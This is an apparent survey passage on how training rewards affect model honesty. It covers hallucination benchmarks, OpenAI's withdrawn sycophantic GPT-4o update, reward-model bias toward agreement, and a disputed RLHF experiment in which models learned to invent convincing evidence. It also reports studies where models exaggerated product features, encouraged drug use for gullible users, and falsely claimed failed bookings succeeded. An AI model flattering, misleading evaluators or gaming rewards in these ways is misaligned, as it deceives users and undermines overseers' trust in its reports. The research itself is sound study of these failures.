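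Rewards of the kind used to train reasoning models can make a model less likely to say that it does not know. In TruthRL's experiments, Llama reasoned step by step before each answer, and the two-valued reward, which is standard for such training, almost eliminated abstention. Wei and colleagues cite *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, a 2025 study by Song, Shi and Zhao, for the same problem. They also found that when the untrained model answered a question many times and took a majority vote, it made fewer errors and abstained more often. After SFT or ordinary reinforcement learning, voting rarely led to an abstention. The model trained with the three-valued reward also reasoned before answering, so reasoning itself did not cause the loss of abstention.

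### How often current models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests whether commercial models guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) describes the first version of the test, which had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, such as law, health and software. Models answer without a search engine or other tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but it doesn't force them to abstain.

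A language model then marks each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, for example, "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it has the same 50% threshold as TruthRL's reward. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero, which is what a model would score if it never answered.

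Scores have risen a great deal since then. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67 at its highest setting, even though the new version dropped questions that had become too easy. It answers 79% of the questions correctly. The 12-point difference implies that about 12% of its answers are wrong and about 9% are partly right or not attempted.

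Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator leaves out every question that the model got right. For Claude Fable 5.2, that leaves 21% of the questions. The model answered 12% of all questions wrong, and 12 out of 21 is about 57%. (Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.) The 57% is therefore the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, not among all its answers. On the rest of those questions, it gave a partial answer or admitted that it didn't know.

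Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4% on its medium setting. The rate alone doesn't measure how much a model knows, because a model can achieve a low rate by declining most questions. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to a small model, LFM3-1.7B. Three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 hold the top places on the leaderboard with net scores of 67, 65 and 64, so Carbon scores at most 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, it therefore answers at most about 66% of the questions correctly, at least 13 percentage points fewer than Claude Fable 5.2.

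A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model's answers are more reliable. In the 2025 results of Jackson and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, against 81% for GPT-5 on its high setting. But Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, which implies that it got about 22% wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, 58% of the answers it gave were wrong. GPT-5 got 39% right and about 49% wrong, so 56% of its answers were wrong. Haiku guessed much less often when it lacked the answer, but the answers the two models did give were about equally unreliable.

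These comparisons also can't show which training method makes a model abstain. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon come from different companies and differ in their pretraining data, post-training and the settings at which they ran. A model with more knowledge will have a higher net score even if it guesses just as readily. The setting also affects the results, since Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy falls from 79% at its highest setting to 77% at its third-highest. TruthRL's experiment is much smaller, but each run used the same starting model and questions, and only the reward for saying "I don't know" changed.

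## Why GPT-4o began to flatter its users

In TruthRL, researchers set the reward for each kind of answer, but a company that rewards a model for pleasing its users leaves that choice to the users, who may prefer answers that flatter them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that praised people and agreed with them so readily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy.

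OpenAI published two accounts of the flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared the week after the release and attributed it to too much focus on "short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May 2025 with details of the training and testing.

### What OpenAI changed and what its tests missed

OpenAI post-trains GPT-4o with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each response. These measure, among other things, whether the response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

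OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Invented numbers can show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores every flattering answer 0.3 below a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 above. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the total weight, the flattering answer's combined score relative to the frank one is 0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.22, so training makes flattery rarer. At 50%, the difference is +0.10, so training makes flattery more common, although neither signal has changed.

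OpenAI knew what it had changed, how the model had done in tests, and that the released version was noticeably more sycophantic, but it was less sure of the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports an experiment that retrained the model without one of the changes, or gives the weight of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. The claim that thumbs-up clicks caused the flattery therefore goes further than OpenAI's own assessment.

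Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the release process had no test for it. The company trusted the positive results and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

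The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained on those clicks will flatter more and also score better in the trial.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. That night it tried to limit the harm by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

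OpenAI then added sycophancy tests and said it would block a release over behavioural problems, such as hallucination or deception, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight in training.

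### What raters and reward models prefer

Sycophancy was already well known. Perez and colleagues (2022) showed that models trained with RLHF tailored their multiple-choice answers to the views users expressed when introducing themselves, for example on politics. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found the same tendency in open-ended tasks with five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to have written it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when users challenged its correct answers.

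To find out whether human ratings encourage flattery, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. They used these comparisons to fit a statistical model that predicted which answer the rater had chosen. Agreement with the user was among the most predictive features, and raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

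The researchers next tested the reward model that Anthropic had trained on human and AI judgements and used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they had it score an answer that agreed with the user and one that corrected the user. The agreeing answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

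The 95% figure exaggerates the problem in ordinary use. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts using a similar reward model, while the bare corrections gave no reasons. Crowd workers also tended to prefer explained corrections, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. They could not look anything up. (The next section covers whether RLHF teaches models to persuade their evaluators.)

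In another test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers about each misconception, and the Claude 2 reward model picked one. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. Even a perfect grader would have picked one about 25% of the time, because no truthful answer was available. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

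Training Claude 2 with reinforcement learning had mixed effects on sycophancy. The model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But it was already sycophantic before this training, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. When Sharma and colleagues instead used the same reward model to choose among up to 32 answers from an older Claude model, the chosen answers repeated mistakes about poets less often. The starting model and the method both differed, so we can't tell which reversed the effect.

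A limitation of much of this work is that agreement is often the right response. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used an AI grader that assessed whether the user's claim was valid as well as how far the answer agreed with it. They applied it to three public datasets of human preferences. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more, equally or less agreeable than the alternative:

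| Dataset | More | Equally | Less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Raters often preferred agreement most strongly when the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that models learn flattery because raters generally prefer agreement.

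But even a weak preference can have a large effect, as the example about muscle and fat showed. When two answers in Anthropic's data differed in how agreeable they were, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time, close to the 62% in that example. More importantly, preferences varied widely with the user's claim and the dataset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these preferences, so they could not directly measure their effect on a model.

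### How a rater's bias becomes a reward

A reward model can learn to favour agreement over correction only from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them, which Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs. When raters choose between two answers that both agree, they show which one they prefer, but not whether they prefer agreement to correction.

Let $P$ be the probability that a rater prefers an agreeing answer $y_1$ to a correcting answer $y_0$. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this probability into a difference in score, $\log[P/(1-P)]$. Averaging over all mixed pairs gives the reward gap:

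$$\mathbb{E}[r(y_1)] - \mathbb{E}[r(y_0)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

Because the formula averages log-odds rather than votes, a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth endorses something dangerous and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins about 54% of all comparisons. But the log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is about −0.09 and the reward gap favours correction. A "strong" preference here means one that nearly all raters share, as the data do not record how much any of them cared.

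The formula is exact only if the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where they don't, and the best-fitting reward model favours correction even though the average log-odds favour agreement. They also prove that a large enough bias still produces a positive gap. For example, if all true and predicted win rates lie between 10% and 90% and the predictions are off by an average of two percentage points, average log-odds above 0.22 (a preference of about 56%) are enough.

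Raters might favour agreement because a supportive answer seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, because the rater is then the person with the misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent raters.

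ChatGPT's thumbs buttons collect this kind of rating. So does Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena showed by far the largest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. This fits the conjecture but is weak evidence for it, because the datasets also differ in their questions and in the tasks raters were given.

### Measured gaps and the smallest penalty

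On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts in the first section's tests, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the user. That share was similar for the three public reward models that Shapira and colleagues used. It was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user offered a hesitant guess. The reward models were small, at about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones. Some of the prompts also involve no real misconception, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

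The gap favours correction on most prompts, so a developer might want to change the reward only where the gap favours agreement. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common. This penalty follows from the odds formula in the first section, where $m_1$ is the average exponentiated reward of agreeing answers and $m_0$ is that of correcting answers.

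Suppose we subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of every agreeing answer. Its exponentiated reward changes from $e^{r/\tau}$ to $e^{(r-\lambda)/\tau}$, so $m_1$ shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\lambda/\tau}$. The correcting answers keep their scores, so $m_0$ stays the same. If $p$ is the frequency of agreement before training and $p'$ the frequency afterwards, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} \;=\; \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1\,e^{-\lambda/\tau}}{m_0}$$

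Agreement stays exactly as common as before when the last fraction equals 1, which means that $e^{\lambda/\tau} = m_1/m_0$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\lambda = \tau\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

A smaller penalty would let agreement increase. If $m_1$ is no larger than $m_0$, training doesn't increase agreement anyway and the penalty is zero.

In the example about muscle and fat, $\tau = 0.5$ and $m_1/m_0 = e$, so the penalty is $0.5 \times \log e = 0.5$. This cancels the 0.5-point lead that endorsing answers had over correcting ones, so endorsement stays at 30% instead of rising to 54%. With stronger training at $\tau = 0.1$, the ratio is $e^5$ and the penalty is still 0.5.

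The penalty is the same in both cases because all answers of one kind have the same score. When scores vary within a kind, the penalty depends on how strong the training is. In the first section's other example, agreeing answers always score 1, while correcting answers score 0 nine times in ten and 3 otherwise. The penalty must be about 0.66 when training is weak ($\tau = 10$), but no penalty is necessary at $\tau = 0.5$, because training at that strength already makes agreement rarer.

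This penalty changes the result of training less than any other way of stopping the increase, as measured by KL divergence. It lowers the total probability of agreeing answers but doesn't change the relative probabilities among agreeing answers or among correcting ones. It doesn't reduce sycophancy that was already there, so in the example the model still endorses the false claim 30% of the time.

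Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, although the rate may still rise on some prompts. They did not train a model with either kind of penalty. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy when they used the corrected reward to select answers.

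The penalty also requires a reliable detector of agreement. A user's opinion may be only implied, and an answer can support it through emphasis or omission without stating agreement. Training against a flawed detector may teach the model to exploit the detector's errors. The detector must also distinguish false beliefs from true ones, or the penalty would discourage the model from agreeing with people who are right. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built to make this distinction matched the majority human judgement on 92% of a sample of 299 answers. They used it to measure sycophancy, not as a reward, so those results don't show how reliable it would be in training.

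### Training for and against sycophancy

The same training method can make a behaviour more or less common, depending on what the grader rewards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.2 3B, using AI judges instead of human raters. They searched thousands of values for 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote two sets of grading instructions for each value, one to reward it and one to reward its opposite.

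The request to Claude Opus didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the instructions encouraged it. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each training run used the same algorithm and ran for 1,000 steps. The researchers measured how often the resulting model wrongly agreed with a user.

On average, the models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the judge rewarded the value, 37.9% when the judge was neutral, and 36.9% when it rewarded the opposite. The difference between the opposing instructions grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3.0 after 1,000. It had the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 points.

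These changes are modest, and the researchers chose the values to find an effect. When they picked 20 values at random, rewarding one sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that innocent-sounding instructions can encourage sycophancy, but not how often they do.

OpenAI reported a much larger reduction when it trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that changing the system prompt, as OpenAI had done in April, has less effect than changing post-training. For GPT-5, OpenAI graded answers for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score was 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering.

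In early trials with real users, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new reward signal may not account for the whole improvement. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same grader for training and testing. If it did, some of the measured gain could come from GPT-5 learning to produce answers that the grader scores well, rather than from a real drop in sycophancy.

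Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back, twice as high as when they didn't.

Relationship advice produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations, so Anthropic concentrated on it. The company identified ways people pushed back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and wrote artificial scenarios with the same patterns. Claude produced two answers to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for the model.

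Anthropic tested the result by having the new model continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 gave sycophantic relationship advice half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved on other kinds of personal guidance, which suggests that the training carried over, since the training scenarios covered only relationships. Anthropic cautions that many things changed between the two models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from this training.

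### How sycophantic current models are

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, made the broadest comparison, covering 102 models from 17 companies. For each of 30 decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger, they wrote two opening messages in which the user leaned different ways. They sent every message to each model and compared the answers with those of the chatbot in their main experiment. That chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. The average model was about as sycophantic as that chatbot, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

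The main experiment also tested whether people want more sycophancy. Some of the 1,500 participants chatted with a version that the researchers had prompted to be more sycophantic, which raised the 29-point difference to 59. These participants found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary chatbot, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

This seems to contradict OpenAI's trial, in which users liked the more sycophantic GPT-4o. Both results could be true if people like some validation but not an unlimited amount, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level people prefer. Their participants were also making economic decisions, whereas many ChatGPT users ask for personal advice. Even though the ordinary chatbot's advice was biased, participants who had leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices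 after using it than participants without a chatbot did.

Information about the user can make sycophancy worse without more training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user just before that user's question. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7.0 percentage points and a range of 0.3 (Claude 4.6 Opus) to 21.4 (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else had little effect. These results make OpenAI's suspicion about memory more plausible, although a short profile right before the question is an easier test than the scattered memories of a real assistant.

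Sycophancy also increases when a user keeps arguing. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had an AI model play a user who is wrong and never gives in. It replied to each answer with a new argument for up to 25 turns. Half of the 200 opening questions assumed something false, and the other half asked for advice based on a stereotype. The table shows how often four commercial models had given in, meaning that they stated the false claim or stereotype as a general truth:

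| Model | False facts, 5 turns | False facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model didn't give the correct fact in its first answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was both a tested model and the judge, so its own results may be biased. A person who checked 100 of the judge's decisions agreed with 88 of them. Few real users argue for 25 turns, but after five turns, three of the four models had already given in on at least 42% of the false facts.

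Tang and colleagues also tested three versions of Olmo 3, a small open model. On the stereotype questions, the base model gave in 8% of the time, the chat version 44% and the reasoning version 62%. The base model often repeated itself instead of engaging with the user, so its low rate isn't comparable with the others, and post-training may not have increased sycophancy as much as these figures suggest.

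Tang and colleagues examined models whose reasoning they could read and checked whether the correct position still appeared in that reasoning when a model gave in to the user. It did in 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, then agreed with the user on the twelfth turn. Its reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out.

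## Does human feedback teach models to mislead? A disputed experiment

Flattery depends on the user having an opinion, but a rater without one may still approve a wrong answer because it looks right. Training that rewards approval could then make a model's wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this happens under ordinary RLHF. Another group later checked their code and found that the training had left out most of the text needed to answer the questions in one of the two tasks. The two groups still disagree about what the experiment showed.

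### The original experiment

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. The programming task used APPS, a collection of problems averaging 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Both tasks have known answers, so Wen and colleagues could measure how often people misjudged the model's work.

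They trained Llama-2-7B on the reading task and DeepSeek-Coder-7B on the programming task, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. They ran the reinforcement learning with three different graders:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments about QuALITY.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from about 39,000 comparisons in Chatbot Arena.
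- For programming, an automatic rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people who checked programs wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average, and the rule was meant to imitate them. Its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

Human evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether the model had written each answer before or after reinforcement learning. For reading, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For programming, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. Three minutes is very little time for the reading task, since a 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,750 words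 and most people would get through about a fifth of it.

The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer as right, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and how often their verdicts were wrong overall:

| Task and grader | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | Wrong verdicts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
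| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Evaluators' approval of the trained models' answers rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, but the answers were hardly more accurate than before. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators' judgments were less accurate than chance.

The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people could not have caused the increase. Evaluators also didn't try less hard with the trained model, since they used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers from both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the other model's.

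The evaluators' comments suggest that before reinforcement learning, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, and that afterwards the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more believable. In an answer about open-access publishing, the trained model made up a passage full of economic statistics, and the evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

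The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Accuracy improved, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose much less. The researchers concluded that the models had learned to mislead because the original reward was flawed. But on the reading task, part of the difference has a simpler explanation. The control models were rewarded only for their choice of answer, so their arguments stayed unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure.

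They also tested a probe for detecting deliberately harmful models. It recognised flawed programs almost perfectly (AUROC 99.3%) when they came from a model that other researchers had trained to write them. On the models trained with ordinary rewards, it did little better than guessing.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) originally wanted to build on this work. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they ran the published code for the reading task with the general reward model and again found that reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter in about 98% of answers, A in some runs and B in others. The published SFT model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

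Chandna and colleagues found two problems in the code. First, it cut each story off after about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, so the model saw only the beginning during training. When they had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set lacked the information needed to answer the question.

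Second, the reward models scored each argument with the question and the two options but without the story, so they had no way to check whether a quotation was real. The task-specific reward model was also trained on human verdicts without the stories in its input.

Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper mentions neither problem. That is slightly unfair, because a table in the paper's appendix lists the task-specific reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them. But the table also omits the story from the inputs to the model being trained, which was given part of it, so few readers could have noticed that the reward model lacked the story.

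To fix both problems, Chandna and colleagues gave both the model and the reward model the full story. This required a model that could read longer texts, so they switched to Llama-3.1-8B. They also had the model write out its reasoning before choosing an answer, whereas the original model had chosen first and then argued for its choice. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

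The programming task has similar but milder problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, but they wrote on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of its result. The programming result is therefore the stronger part of the original evidence, although its grader was an automatic test rather than a model of human preferences.

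### Limits of the re-examination

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings, without human evaluators. Their corrected model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody has measured how often people would accept those wrong answers. A model can become more misleading even as it becomes more accurate, if its remaining errors are harder to spot.

In their summary, they attribute the reward hacking in the original experiment entirely to the missing information, but their results contradict this. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but the reward hacking did not return. The older model, the order of answer and reasoning, or the original prompts must therefore also have contributed to the original result.

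One possible cause is a check on quotations. The new prompts describe a system that marks each quotation as genuine or unverified, and they instruct the reward model not to trust unverified ones. A reward model could use these marks to penalise invented evidence even without the story. Chandna and colleagues did not test the changes separately because each run took eight high-end processors about three days.

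They also define reward hacking narrowly, counting it only when the reward rises and accuracy falls. A model whose arguments became more convincing while its accuracy stayed at 50% would not count, but it would fit the pattern Wen and colleagues reported, in which approval rose and accuracy hardly changed. Only a study with human evaluators could rule out this pattern.

Some of the improvement to 72% may also come from learning the answer format. On the training curve, accuracy starts at 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, probably because the model often failed to give a usable answer at first. Chandna and colleagues note that it sometimes ran out of space before reaching one. Still, 72% is well above 50%, so the model also became better at choosing the right answer.

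### The original authors' reply

Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version. They describe their experiment as a "model organism", meaning a system built to study a failure under controlled conditions, and say they included the reward models' flaws on purpose. They had not rewarded, demonstrated or asked for deception, so they maintain that the deception of human evaluators was unintended. They left the story out of the reward model's input to imitate a person without time to check a long text. They defend the shortened stories by saying that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the largest developers may face the same problem.

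It is reasonable to study a grader that cannot check an answer, since many real raters are in that position. But the evaluators in the human study had three minutes to search the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was meant to imitate. The reply cites earlier experiments in which judges also did not see the full passage. Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations and, in some versions, a debate between two models.

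The paper also called its method a "standard RLHF pipeline", which doesn't seem to fit an experiment where the model usually could not have known the answer. The reading experiment is better evidence about RLHF when both the model and the grader lack the necessary information than about RLHF in general. No later study appears to have repeated the experiment with both the corrections and human evaluators.

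### When the grader cannot check the answer

If neither the model nor the grader knows what the story says, the model can only guess between A and B. Whether the guess is right is unrelated to how convincing the argument is, so the reward gap for accuracy is zero and accuracy stays near 50%. Convincing arguments still get higher rewards, so training makes them more common.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 20% of a model's arguments are convincing, and evaluators accept 70% of wrong answers that come with a convincing argument and 35% of those that don't. Overall, they accept 42% of wrong answers. If convincing arguments score one point higher and $\tau = 0.5$, training multiplies their odds by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so their share rises to about 65%. Evaluators now accept about 58% of wrong answers, although the model is no more accurate.

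The reading task also required the model to pick an answer and defend it, so it could not earn a reward by pointing out that the story was cut off. With an informed grader and an option to abstain, a model that lacks the information could at least learn to say so, as in the experiments on short factual questions.

In other cases, the model has information that the grader lacks, as with the shopping assistants from the first section. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained these assistants on ratings from simulated customers who could not see the products' features. A larger Llama model played the customers.

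The later measurements in *Machine Bullshit* show that the assistant's claims were much less informative after this training. Liang and colleagues found that when a product had the feature a customer wanted, Llama-3-8b said so in 87.5% of cases before training and 97.8% after. But false claims about products without the feature rose much more, as the first section described. For a customer unsure whether a product had the feature, hearing the claim would have multiplied the odds that it did by about 7.4 before training, but only by about 1.4 afterwards.

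*RLHS* also tested asking for the rating later as a remedy. A customer who rates the assistant straight after the conversation has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the purchase and told the simulated customer whether the product met the requirement before asking for a rating. The assistant cannot change the product's features by exaggerating them, so exaggeration no longer raises its rating.

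They then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8b, both trained with DPO. One had learned from immediate ratings and the other from ratings after the outcome:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
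| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the customer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. People couldn't tell the two assistants apart by immediate satisfaction, although one left customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

This is stronger evidence for the mechanism than the disputed reading experiment, because the assistant could see the product data and real people experienced the consequences. However, the training ratings came from a language model, and the shopping task was designed to make pleasing customers conflict with informing them.

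### Annotators and users

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial systems, but through training on feedback from users rather than hired annotators. The GPT-4o update is a likely example.

The difference matters because developers have more control over annotators than over users. They can train annotators, pay them for accuracy, and give them documents and enough time to check an answer. Fact-checked rewards go further by replacing the rater's impression with evidence. Users often ask a question because they don't know the answer, and they may have a stake in hearing a particular one. They choose when to give feedback, and most never do.

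The disputed experiment falls partly on both sides of this line. Its general reward model, the one used in the rerun, learned from Chatbot Arena votes, which come from users but, unlike thumbs-up clicks, compare two answers side by side.

User feedback can also teach a model to treat people differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed problems such as drug use, and some rewarded the model for encouraging the habit. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habit, while giving everyone else proper advice. An average over all users could easily miss such behaviour. But the researchers had written hints of gullibility into these users'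 backgrounds, which probably made them easier to identify than vulnerable people in real life.

In another setting, the model learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed and the user couldn't see the error. A hired annotator with the same limited view would probably believe the claim too, so replacing users with annotators helps only if the annotators can see more.

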